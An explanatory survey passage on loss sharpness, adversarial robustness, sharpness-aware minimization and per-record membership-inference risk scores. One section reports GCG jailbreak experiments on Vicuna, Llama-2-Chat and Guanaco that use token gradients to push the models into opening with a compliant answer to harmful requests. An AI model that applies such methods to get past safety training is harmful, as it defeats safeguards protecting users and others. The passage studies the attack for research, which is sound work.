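The last term also lacks a factor of ‖w‖³, which it needs because the equivalent weight change is proportional to w. For example, a model might have one feature equal to the input x, and two classes with scores 50x and −50x. At x = 0.5 the model is almost certain of the first class, and both the gradient and κ are practically zero. Moving the input to −0.5 raises the loss to 50, but the bound allows a rise of only 0.67. Once the missing factor is included, the guaranteed distance shrinks as the weights grow. The qualitative conclusion still holds, since any estimate based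 on derivatives at one point becomes unreliable further away. Walter and colleagues do not present the bound as a tight guarantee, and L is usually large and hard to compute for a deep network.

### Flattening a network without changing its decisions

As with the logistic classifier, multiplying w by a constant s greater than 1 lowers κ by making the network more confident. Walter and colleagues used this scaling to vary sharpness without retraining. They tested ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

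The first attack was very weak, with 25 PGD steps and a total ℓ2 length of 0.025, and the original ResNet-18 kept 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under it. Larger values of s reduced the average rise in loss almost to zero. With s = 50, the loss on an example image stayed nearly constant for part of the attack and then rose steeply. The distance to this steep rise varied between images and was longer for those with lower initial sharpness. This correlation, which was weaker on CIFAR-100, suggests that κ can help rank images within one model, although the model's confidence provides much of the same information.

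A stronger attack, ten PGD steps with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, reduced the original ResNet-18's accuracy to 0%. The scaled network with s = 100 kept its normal accuracy of 93% under the same attack. But every adversarial example made on the original network also fooled the scaled networks, so flattening had only caused gradient masking.

The measure also failed to identify a network that was more robust. Walter and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on adversarial examples, and its loss stayed low over distances about 20 times as long as in the ordinary network. The trace of its Hessian was nevertheless higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. Adversarial training had made the network less confident, which raises this kind of sharpness.

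### Confident mistakes in flat regions

The same group had already found in *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) that adversarial examples often end up in flat regions. They ran ten PGD steps against the same four architectures and measured relative sharpness after each step. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step, when the label flipped, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. On CIFAR-100, sharpness was already fairly high at the unaltered images, but the attack still ended in a very flat region.

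The formula for κ explains this pattern. At the boundary between two classes, the model divides its probability between them, so the sum in the formula is large. As the attack continues, the model becomes confident in the wrong class, so the sum shrinks again. A flat loss around an input is therefore not evidence that the prediction is correct.

Adversarial training moved these flat regions further from the original images. The researchers trained WideResNets with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with a limit of 12/255. Sharpness peaked later in the attack for models trained with larger limits, and adversarial examples for models trained with limits above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions throughout. With an attack limit of 24/255, adversarial examples for these models also reached flat regions.

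A long attack leaves images in regions where the loss is unusually flat, so sharpness might help detect it. In a preliminary test with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, a single threshold on relative sharpness separated clean from adversarial images with 92% accuracy. The test didn't include an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could stop soon after the label flips, where sharpness matches that of an ordinary image.

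The pattern was weaker in language models. Walter and colleagues attacked Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B with GCG, a jailbreak that uses token gradients, for 100 iterations on each of 100 harmful requests. The attack aims to make the model begin its answer with a particular compliant phrase, and they measured average relative sharpness over that phrase's tokens. For Vicuna, sharpness first rose and then slowly declined. The decline was less clear for Guanaco, and for Llama-2 the prompts stayed in comparatively sharp regions. Some individual attacks on each model showed both the rise and the decline.

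Walter and colleagues attribute the difference to the discrete choice of tokens and the weakness of available attacks, and expect stronger attacks to reach flatter regions. Based on the formula, a simple explanation for the Llama-2 result may be that the attack seldom made the model confident in the compliant phrase. If so, sharpness would mainly reflect how far the attack had progressed.

### Flatness of the loss on adversarial examples

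The best-known evidence in favour of flatness concerns a different loss. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) studied adversarially trained models to see whether flatness could explain why some training methods avoid robust overfitting, in which robustness keeps improving only on the training images.

They measured the flatness of the robust loss, which is the highest loss an attacker can cause within the permitted change to the image:

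R(θ) = max { L(x + δ; θ) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

Average-case sharpness of this loss is the mean of R(θ + ν) − R(θ) over random weight changes ν and test images. In each layer, ν could be up to half as long as the weight vector. The researchers ran a new attack after every weight change, since the old adversarial examples might no longer be the worst.

Across their CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between this sharpness and the robust loss on test images was 0.85, compared with 0.54 for worst-case sharpness. The table shows some of the methods, with attacks limited to changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Robust error is the share of test images that the model misclassifies under AutoAttack. Early stopping means keeping the most robust version of the model reached during training.

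| Training method | Sharpness of the robust loss | Robust error after full training | Robust error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1.21 | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| With a smooth activation function (SiLU) | 1.71 | 60.0% | 53.7% |
| With Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 0.28 | 58.6% | 56.9% |
| With worst-case weight changes (AT-AWP) | 0.35 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
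| With additional unlabelled images | 0.32 | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Flatter models were usually more robust, but flatness predicted robustness only roughly. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest model in the table, yet its robust error was moderate rather than the lowest, while SiLU made the model sharper and slightly more robust. The last column suggests that much of the benefit comes from preventing overfitting. AT-AWP, which combines adversarial training with the kind of weight change SAM uses, reduced robust error by 8.5 percentage points after full training but by only one point with early stopping.

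Flatness of the ordinary loss doesn't support the same inference. The usual argument for flat minima is that the loss on new data resembles the training loss with slightly different weights, so the loss at a flat minimum stays low when the data change. Stutz and colleagues apply this argument to the robust loss, where it explains why robustness learned on the training images carries over to test images. A model that never trained on adversarial examples has no such robustness to carry over, however flat its ordinary loss. Stutz and colleagues say that flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to correlate with robustness. They also found no correlation between robustness and the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which fell from 1,990 to 505 when they scaled up one model's weights without affecting its robustness.

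Their measure also takes more computation than measuring the robust loss directly, because it averages over ten random weight changes and each one needs its own attack. But it is useful for explaining why some kinds of adversarial training work better than others.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) tracks sharpness during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a squared-error loss and the whole training set for each update. Sharpness first rises, as in ordinary training, but then oscillates and declines over the long run. Small random changes to the loss at each step didn't produce this decline, so it probably comes from the adversarial examples. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2026) uses flat minima to explain why altering the training images makes models more robust to several kinds of change in the data.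 This fits a result of Stutz and colleagues, who reduced robust error to 54.0% and sharpness to 0.49 by adding automatically chosen image alterations to adversarial training.

### SAM without adversarial examples

Training with SAM tests the original idea more directly because it flattens the ordinary loss without using adversarial examples. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, reported that SAM makes image classifiers harder to fool without lowering their ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, SAM raised accuracy under attack from 13.6% to 28.3% when the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255. When the limit was 2/255, accuracy rose only from 1.7% to 6.5%, whereas models trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept between 47% and 52%.

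*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) added tests with AutoAttack because a weak attack could have exaggerated the gain from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). The ℓ2 limit was 32/255, or about half a brightness step per pixel value if spread evenly over a CIFAR image. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent gave 31.7% accuracy under attack and 94.5% without an attack. SAM gave 51.8% and 94.7%. Two forms of adversarial training gave 79.5% and 84.8% under attack, and 84.5% and 89.2% without one. Since AutoAttack includes a black-box attack, gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

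The size of the gain depends on the comparison and the network. The paper opens with an increase from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, but the 3.4% is for a model trained with Adam, and SGD reached 11.4%. On CIFAR-10, SAM with a smaller weight change improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.9 percentage points for one ResNet, but by only 2.4 for a wider one and 2.9 for a vision transformer. For a small language model that classified film reviews, SAM reduced the success rates of two attacks that replace words from 22.7% to 17.1% and from 84.1% to 74.5%.

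Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested larger changes. They attacked ResNet-50 models on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD, each time trying to force a particular wrong label. This is harder than causing just any mistake, so the accuracies at 1/255 are higher than in the other studies.

| Limit per pixel | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
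|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 61.6% |

SAM helps only against input changes much smaller than the usual test limit of 8/255. At 5/255 and above, it made no practical difference.

Researchers disagree about why sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) improves adversarial robustness. Zhang and colleagues argue that SAM, like adversarial training, leads a model to rely more on robust features. They prove this for a linear classifier whose inputs have one strong feature, which small changes can't reverse, and many weak features, which have an average value of η in the direction of the correct label. Adversarial training with input changes of up to ε multiplies the relative weight of the strong feature by η/(η − ε), which is 2 when ε is half of η. SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ρ²,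 where ρ is the size of the weight change. This increase is less than 1% when ρ = 0.1, so the theorem predicts an effect in the right direction, but a very small one.

Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation. Some adversarial examples rely on patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter, and these tend to fool other networks as well. Others rely on quirks of one set of weights. To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers compared the outputs of four more networks, trained in the same way from different starting weights, on the original and altered images. With alterations limited to 1/255, the share of successful attacks that barely affected these other networks was 23.1% after ordinary training and 0.5% with SAM.

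They then measured how large a change was needed to alter the predictive patterns. The average was about 3.3/255 per pixel for both ordinary training and SAM, and 13/255 for adversarial training. SAM therefore seems to remove many of the model's individual quirks without making its predictive patterns more robust. This explanation fits the accuracy results better than Zhang and colleagues' does, because SAM's advantage disappears at roughly the size of change that can alter those patterns.

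If flatness were responsible, an even flatter model should be more robust. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) tests a version of SAM that sizes each weight change to produce a fixed first-order rise in the loss, which makes training respond more to curvature. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained this way was flatter than one trained with SAM, as measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace. Its accuracy under PGD was also higher, at 29.9% compared with 27.5% for a limit of 1/255 per pixel, and 37.2% compared with 36.3% for an ℓ2 limit of 32/255. The gains on CIFAR-10 were also between 0.8 and 2.5 percentage points. The paper doesn't report results for larger input changes or for AutoAttack, so it gives no evidence that further flattening would extend SAM's protection beyond very small attacks.

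## Sensitivity to one training example and membership inference

Membership inference exploits how much a model depends on one training record, unlike an adversarial attack, which exploits how the model responds to its input. Models depend much more on some records than on others in the same dataset.

### The memorization score

A common measure of this dependence, which Feldman and Zhang (2020) applied to image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, is the memorization score. For record i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, in a training set D, it is

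mem(i) = Pr[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on D ] − Pr[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on D without record i ]

The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If models label a photograph correctly 95% of the time when trained with it and 15% of the time when trained without it, its memorization score is 0.80. A typical photograph scores close to zero because the model can learn to label it from the other examples of its class. Unusual and mislabelled photographs tend to score high.

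The memorization score is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate of a simple attack, in which the attacker calls a record a member if the model labels it correctly. For the photograph above, these rates are 95% and 15%. Differential privacy limits the gap between the two rates, so it also limits the score. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no record can score above about 0.46.

However, the score counts only whether the prediction is right. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% when trained with the record and 90% when trained without it, the score is zero, but an attacker who can see the probabilities may still tell the two cases apart. A high score also doesn't guarantee that an attacker can confidently identify a training record, since a false-positive rate of 15% is far too high for that. Estimating the score, like running LiRA, requires training many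 models with and without each record, so the score is more useful for checking a proxy than as a proxy.

### A record's contribution to one training step

A record affects the model through its gradient. With learning rate η and batches of B records, one step of ordinary training is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) · Σ gⱼ

where gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on record j with respect to the weights, and the sum runs over the batch. If record i were missing from the sum, the new weights would differ by (η/B)gᵢ, so this is the record's contribution to the step. To first order, the contribution lowers the record's own loss by (η/B)‖gᵢ‖². With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256, a record with a gradient norm of 10 moves the weights by about 0.004 and lowers its own loss by about 0.04. A record with a gradient norm of 0.1 moves the weights a hundredth as far and lowers its own loss by only a ten-thousandth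 as much.

Differentially private training limits this contribution. Before adding up the gradients, it shortens any that are longer than a fixed length C, which is known as clipping:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

It then adds random noise to the sum, with a standard deviation proportional to C. Clipping has to come first because the noise must hide the largest contribution any record could make, and without a limit on that contribution, no fixed amount of noise would be enough.

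Suppose the standard deviation of the noise equals C, and an attacker sees the result of a single step and knows every other record in the batch. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can then have a true-positive rate above 1.8%. If one record's gradient were ten times as long as C and training didn't clip it, the attacker would identify that record almost every time. Leakage adds up over many steps, so a real training run needs more noise for the same protection, although choosing the batches at random reduces the amount needed.

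The general guarantee covers the worst case. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) describes work that calculates a separate guarantee for each record from its gradient norms during private training. On common benchmark datasets, many records have much stronger protection than the general guarantee implies, because their gradients are usually shorter than C.

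Clipping and noise also make models less accurate. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025) point out in *Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* that VaultGemma, which they considered the best differentially private language model at the time, performed about as well as GPT-2, from 2019. Developers who won't accept such a loss need a way to find the records most at risk, which is the main reason for per-record scores.

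### Leverage in linear regression

In linear regression, one can calculate exactly how much a model depends on a record. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the labels in the training set:

ŷᵢ = Σⱼ hᵢⱼ yⱼ

A record's leverage score, h, is the weight hᵢᵢ that its own label receives, so if the label rises by 1, the fitted value rises by h. Leverage scores lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the inputs. They add up to d, the number of input features, so their average over n records is d/n.

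For a model with one feature and no intercept, the leverage of record i is xᵢ² divided by the sum of the squared inputs. With inputs of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, that sum is 40, so the first four records have a leverage of 0.025 each and the last has 0.9. An error in the last record's label therefore shifts the model's prediction for that record by 90% of the error.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Generalized Leverage Score for Scalable Assessment of Privacy Vulnerability*, used this to derive how well an attacker can detect a record. They assume that each label equals a true linear function of the input plus independent normal noise εᵢ with variance σ². Least squares fits the linear part without error, so only the noise remains in the residual, the difference between the label and the fitted value. For a member it is

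rᵢ = εᵢ − Σⱼ hᵢⱼ εⱼ = (1 − h)εᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} hᵢⱼ εⱼ

The noise terms are independent, so the variance is σ² times the sum of the squared coefficients. A standard property of least squares is that Σⱼ hᵢⱼ² = h, which means that the terms with j ≠ i contribute h − h². The variance for a member is therefore

σ² [ (1 − h)² + h − h² ] = σ²(1 − h)

For a non-member, Dorseuil and colleagues take a new label for the same input, with fresh noise ε̃ that the model has never seen. Nothing cancels, and the variance is

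σ² [ 1 + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ² ] = σ²(1 + h)

The best attack on a given record calls it a member if its squared residual is below a threshold. With m outputs per record, each with its own noise, the squared residuals follow a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, scaled by one of these two variances. If F is the cumulative distribution function and α the false-positive rate, the true-positive rate is

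TPR = F( (1 + h)/(1 − h) · F⁻¹(α) )

The table gives the result at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Leverage | Residual variance, member | Residual variance, non-member | TPR with one output | TPR with ten outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9σ² | 1.1σ² | 1.1% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5σ² | 1.5σ² | 1.7% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.1σ² | 1.9σ² | 4.4% | nearly 100% |

With a single output, even a leverage of 0.9 helps the attacker little, because a non-member's residual is also close to zero fairly often. With ten outputs, a non-member's residuals are rarely all close to zero. A ten-class classifier also has ten outputs, but the errors in those outputs are not independent, so the last column doesn't predict results for such a model.

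The result also explains why Carlini and colleagues found that a high loss is better evidence of non-membership than a low loss is of membership. The residual distributions for members and non-members have the same centre and differ only in width, so a very large residual almost always belongs to a non-member, whereas small residuals are common in both groups.

The derivation understates the risk in the usual membership game, where neither a non-member's input nor its label is in the training set. A non-member's residual variance is then σ²/(1 − h), which for a leverage of 0.5 is 2σ² instead of 1.5σ². With ten outputs, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 34% to 58%.

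### What the label adds

Leverage alone gives a record's risk averaged over all the labels it might have had. But an auditor has a particular record with a particular label. Dorseuil and colleagues changed their theory in a later version of the paper, which also has a new title. They now hold the record fixed, treat the rest of the training set as random, and calculate how much the squared error on the record rises when it is left out. For large datasets, the average rise is approximately

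2ε² · h̄ / (n − d)

Here ε is the difference between the record's label and the true linear function, and h̄ measures how far the record's input lies from the centre of the data, relative to their spread. An unusual input is much less of a problem if its label fits the general pattern, because the other records would have led the model to nearly the same prediction. The expected rise in loss is proportional to h̄ and to the square of ε.

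An auditor doesn't know ε or the true function, but can estimate the rise from the finished model. If e is the residual of a training record, leaving the record out would change it to e/(1 − h), so the squared error would rise by

e² [ 1/(1 − h)² − 1 ]

Deep networks have no such exact formula, so Dorseuil and colleagues use two approximations. In the linear case, the influence estimate is 2e²h and the Newton estimate is 2e²h/(1 − h). With a residual e of 1 and a leverage h of 0.1, the influence estimate is 0.20, the Newton estimate is 0.22, and the exact value is 0.23. At a leverage of 0.5, they are 1, 2, and 3. Both estimates are too low for the records with the highest leverage, the influence estimate more so.

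### From linear regression to deep networks

To define leverage for any differentiable model, Dorseuil and colleagues ask how much the model's output for a record would change if the record's own label changed slightly. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient is zero. Changing one label changes that record's gradient, so the weights have to shift until the average is zero again. The inverse of the Hessian converts the change in the gradient into the shift in the weights. The matrix J, which contains the derivatives of the outputs for the record with respect to the weights, then converts the shift into a change in the outputs. For the cross-entropy loss, the result is

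(1/n) · J H⁻¹ Jᵀ

where H is the Hessian of the average training loss with respect to the weights. The inverse gives the most weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat. The training set as a whole hardly constrains the weights in those directions, so a single record can move them a long way.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian is invertible, but deep networks usually violate both assumptions. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, which is known as damping. The size of the Hessian is also a problem, since a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries. An iterative solver can avoid storing the matrix, but every iteration needs a pass through the training data, so scoring all the records takes time proportional to the square of their number.

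Their shortcut is to treat every layer except the last as fixed. The last layer is then an ordinary linear or logistic regression on the network's final features, and its Hessian has only about 5,000 rows for a ResNet-18 with ten classes. The shortcut ignores whatever the earlier layers have memorized, but it worked better than the full calculation in their experiments. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the last-layer influence estimate took 30 seconds, and the 1% of records it ranked highest included 24% of the 1% most exposed. The full-network estimate took more than two hours and found 15%. It needed heavy damping, which distorts the estimates, so the comparison doesn't show that the earlier layers are irrelevant.

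### How well the leave-one-out estimates find exposed records

The later version of the paper tests the estimates on eight combinations of dataset and model, including images, text and tables of numbers. For each combination, the researchers trained 200 reference models for LiRA and 16 target models, then ranked the training records by how often LiRA classified them correctly. The table gives the share of the 1% most exposed records that also rank in the top 1% by each score. Random guessing would find 1% of them.

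| Data and model | Training loss | Gradient norm | Newton estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-cell images, linear classifier on fixed features | 33.2% | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| California house prices, small network | 22.6% | 4.5% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 17.3% | 8.4% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 7.4% | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| Film-review phrases, BERT-tiny | 5.4% | 0.6% | 7.1% |

The Newton estimate did best in every row, but it missed more than half of the most exposed records except on the blood-cell images. It works better when the auditor can flag more records than are truly at risk. With exposure ranked by LiRA's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, the 5% of records with the highest influence estimates included 66% of the 1% most exposed on CIFAR-10 and 37% on CIFAR-100.

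These differences almost disappear in a correlation over all records. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with LiRA's success rate was 0.813 for the loss, 0.811 for the gradient norm and 0.814 for the Newton estimate. Yet the Newton estimate found three times as many of the most exposed records as the gradient norm. Most records lie in the middle of the ranking, where LiRA does little better than guessing and the order hardly matters to an auditor. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy can find the records at greatest risk.

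The estimates can also help identify vulnerable records before a model trains on them. Among records that a CIFAR-10 model had not yet seen, the 5% with the highest Newton estimates included 79% of the records that LiRA would most easily detect, defined as the top 1%. Ranking by plain loss did nearly as well, at 75%. The loss on an unseen record shows how badly a model trained on the other data predicts its label, and training on the record would hide this.

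The method did worse than the loss in the largest test, a ResNet-50 trained on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. Flagging 5% of the records by loss caught 22% of the most exposed 1%, while flagging by the Newton estimate caught 18%. Some of these models had reached 99% accuracy on their training images, and the leverage scores ranked the records almost as the loss did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.59 on CIFAR-100. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest that the near-perfect fit to the training images is one cause of the worse result, and that the further approximation they needed for such a large last layer may be another.

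### The gradient norm at the end of training

Since a record's gradient is its contribution to a training step, the simplest proxy is the norm of that gradient in the finished model. Pollock and colleagues tested it on a WideResNet, an image classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs. LiRA, with 256 reference models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, identified 2,435 of those images as members. They then counted how many of the 250 images that each proxy ranked highest (1% of the training set) were among the 2,435. About 10% of randomly chosen images would be.

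| Score | Share of its top 250 that LiRA identified |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm with respect to the weights | 20% |
| Input gradient norm | 20% |
| Final loss | 21% |
| Spread of the loss over the course of training | 92% |

The gradient norm was only twice as good as chance. On CIFAR-100, however, it reached 22%, slightly worse than choosing at random, because LiRA identified 24% of all the training images there. The input gradient norm predicts adversarial vulnerability fairly well, but it was no more useful than the gradient norm for finding exposed records.

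The successful score for a training record is the 75th percentile of its losses after each epoch minus the 25th percentile. This difference is small if the model learns the record in the fifth of 100 epochs, because both percentiles are close to zero, or if the model never learns it, because both are high. The difference is large for records that the model learns only after many epochs. Pollock and colleagues give the example of a frog of an unusual colour, whose loss stayed high until about epoch 70 and then fell almost to zero.

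To check this explanation, they compared two groups of 100 images that all had a high loss at epoch 11. LiRA identified 29% of the images in the group whose loss eventually fell close to zero, and 12% in the group whose loss was still fairly high at the end. A model depends more on an image it had to memorize to label correctly than on one it never quite learned.

A record learned late can still end with a very small gradient. With the cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct label. Suppose p averages 0.5 for an ordinary image during the first five epochs and is 0.99 for the remaining 95. For an unusual image, p is 0.1 for 70 epochs and 0.999 for the last 30. Summed over all epochs, 1 − p is about 3.5 for the ordinary image and 63 for the unusual one. If nothing else differs, the unusual image's gradients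 have a total size about 18 times as large, but its final gradient is only a tenth as large.

Linear regression gives the same result more directly. If a training record has leverage h, its residual is 1 − h times what it would have been had the model been trained without it. At a leverage of 0.9, including the record in training removes 90% of its residual and shrinks its gradient in the same proportion. The more closely a model fits one particular record, the less evidence of that record remains in the final gradient. The Newton estimate partly corrects for this by dividing by 1 − h.

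The results also depend on how completely a model fits its training data. The WideResNet was more than 99% accurate on its training images, which leaves little information in the final loss or the final gradient. Gradients from earlier in training may be more useful. Pollock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tobaben and colleagues, who found that the average gradient norm over all of training correlated strongly with the success of membership inference.

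Tracking the loss added no measurable training time when the developer could reuse losses already computed during training, and about 20% when it required an extra pass through the data. On other datasets and networks, LiRA also identified between 79% and 97% of the records in the score's top 1%. When Pollock and colleagues counted a record as exposed if any of three strong attacks identified it, the score's figure was 93%, close to the 96% for an attack that trains two reference models.

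Only someone who recorded the losses during training can compute this score. An outside auditor who receives a finished model has to use an estimate like that of Dorseuil and colleagues or run an attack. The score ranks records but has no natural threshold, so it doesn't show how many are at risk. The 92% also doesn't mean that the score found most of the exposed records. When Pollock and colleagues flagged 5% of the training set, 76% of the flagged records were exposed, but these made up only 39% of all the records that LiRA identified.

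In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019), Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr trained a classifier to recognize members of the training set from the target model's gradients and other internal signals. This attack requires access to the model's weights. Stronger attacks that need only the model's outputs, such as LiRA, have since made it less important.

### Gradient uniqueness

A large gradient matters less if many other records push the weights in the same direction, since the model would learn much the same thing without this one. Abdelghafar and colleagues therefore compare each gradient with those of the other records. The gradient uniqueness of record i at a given training step is

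uᵢ = gᵢᵀ S⁺ gᵢ, where S = Σ_{j≠i} gⱼ gⱼᵀ

The sum covers all the records that might have been in the training set, and S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S, which equals its ordinary inverse when one exists. For example, if a model has two weights and S has rows (100, 0) and (0, 1), the other gradients lie mostly along the first weight. A gradient of (5, 0) then has a uniqueness of 0.25, while the shorter gradient (0, 2) has a uniqueness of 4. With inputs in place of gradients, the same formula gives h/(1 − h), so gradient uniqueness is closely related to leverage.

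The measure comes from a bound on how much the finished model reveals about a record's membership, in bits. One bit would settle the question for an attacker who starts with even odds. The derivation begins with the fact that an attacker who sees only the final weights can't learn more than one who sees the batch gradient at every step. The total information is therefore at most the sum of what each step reveals. If the batch gradients follow a normal distribution, the information in one step depends on how much the record widens that distribution, and this in turn depends on uᵢ. When half of the possible records are in the training set and the batches are small, the limit for one step is approximately

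½ log₂ [ (1 + uᵢ) / √(1 + 2uᵢ) ]

The bound is about 0.10 bits for a step with a uniqueness of 1 and about 0.00004 bits for a step with a uniqueness of 0.01. Abdelghafar and colleagues score a record by summing its uniqueness over the steps, but two records with the same score can have very different bounds. For example, one step with a uniqueness of 1 allows about 30 times as much information as 100 steps with a uniqueness of 0.01.

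The bound also differs from a differential privacy guarantee because it limits the average information over random choices of the training set. If an attacker could determine the record's membership with certainty from one model in a hundred and learn nothing from the others, the average would be only 0.01 bits.

Abdelghafar and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation needs two assumptions that don't hold in general. The batch gradients must be close to normally distributed, and each record's gradient must lie in the span of the others. The second assumption is doubtful for large networks, since 50,000 gradients can span at most 50,000 of the 11 million dimensions of a ResNet-18. The pseudoinverse also ignores any component outside the span of the other gradients, so a record whose gradient was perpendicular to all the others would have a uniqueness of zero, although it could be the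 easiest to detect.

In their experiments, Abdelghafar and colleagues kept only the diagonal of S, because the full matrix would have been too large. This avoids giving such a record a score of zero, but the score is no longer the quantity in the bound, so only the experiments can support its use. They tested it on three image datasets, with a convolutional network or a ResNet, and on film reviews, with a classifier based on the language model BERT. On all four datasets, a membership attack from 2018 succeeded more often on records with higher gradient uniqueness. They don't report results for LiRA or for low false-positive rates, so it is unclear how well the score predicts which records a strong attack can identify with confidence.

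They also used the score as a defence. They ranked the CIFAR-10 records with a small model after one epoch, removed the 10% with the highest scores and trained a larger model on the rest. This lowered the attack's AUC from 0.73 to 0.51, close to random guessing, while test accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.3%. Differentially private training with ε = 8 also reduced the attack to random guessing, but test accuracy was only 47.2%. On CIFAR-100, they had to remove 20% of the records for similar protection, and accuracy fell from 49.6% to 34.9%.

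The comparison favours removal because it uses one fairly weak attack and an average measure of its success. Differential privacy also limits stronger attacks, including ones not yet invented. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini et al., 2022) showed that removing the exposed records can make others more exposed, although the overall risk still fell in its experiments. An auditor should therefore rescore the remaining records on the retrained model after any removal.

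### Tests on language models

The tests of these scores on text used models that are small by current standards. Dorseuil and colleagues tested the two-layer BERT-tiny in the table above and also BERT-base, where they trained only a linear classifier on top of fixed features. On BERT-base, the Newton estimate placed 1.8% of the most exposed records in its top 1%, and the loss placed 2.3%, both barely better than the 1% expected by chance. With 768 features and more than 67,000 training records, the average leverage is about 0.01, so the classifier probably memorized too little for any score to detect. The BERT classifier of Abdelghafar and colleagues gives some evidence that gradient uniqueness works for text, but again only against the older attack. All three models classify text rather than generate it.

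For models that generate text, even the attack results used to judge a proxy vary between training runs. Hayes and colleagues repeatedly trained a model with 140 million parameters, changing the order of the data, and measured how often LiRA correctly identified each training record. For many records, the probability of correct identification was close to 50%, and the standard deviation between runs averaged 0.14. The attack could thus classify the same record as a member in one run and a non-member in the next. A score can reliably predict the outcome for such a record only if it captures what happened in that particular run.

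Loss is also harder to track in large language models because they are often trained on each record only once, so the developer would need extra passes through the data to follow a record's loss over time. Each record then contributes directly to one training step, and later steps can overwrite what the model learned from it. Hayes and colleagues found that longer records and records from late in training were generally easier to detect. Repetition also increased the risk. A model with 44 million parameters trained twice on half of the data was easier to attack (AUC 0.744) than one trained once on all of the data (AUC 0.620).

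A model may not reproduce a record even if the record is easy to detect. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 of which were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of obtaining the text.

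## Input loss curvature as a sign of memorization

Input loss curvature is the trace of the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. It may seem an odd measure of memorization, because it describes the effect of slightly changing an image, while memorization concerns the effect of leaving the image out of the training set. It is appealing because a single training run can provide it for every example, whereas memorization scores require thousands of trained models. Experiments on image classifiers support a link between curvature and memorization, but the theorems meant to explain that link are too weak to do so.

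### Estimating the trace without the Hessian

For a 32-by-32 colour image, the Hessian has 3,072 rows and more than nine million entries. Hutchinson's estimator gives its trace without computing them. It draws a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and uses the fact that

vᵀHv = Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ vᵢvⱼ

The product vᵢvⱼ is always 1 when i = j and averages zero otherwise, so only the diagonal entries remain in the average, which equals the trace. The vector Hv comes from the difference between two gradients a small step h apart:

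Hv ≈ [ ∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x) ] / h

With ten random vectors, one image needs 11 gradients.

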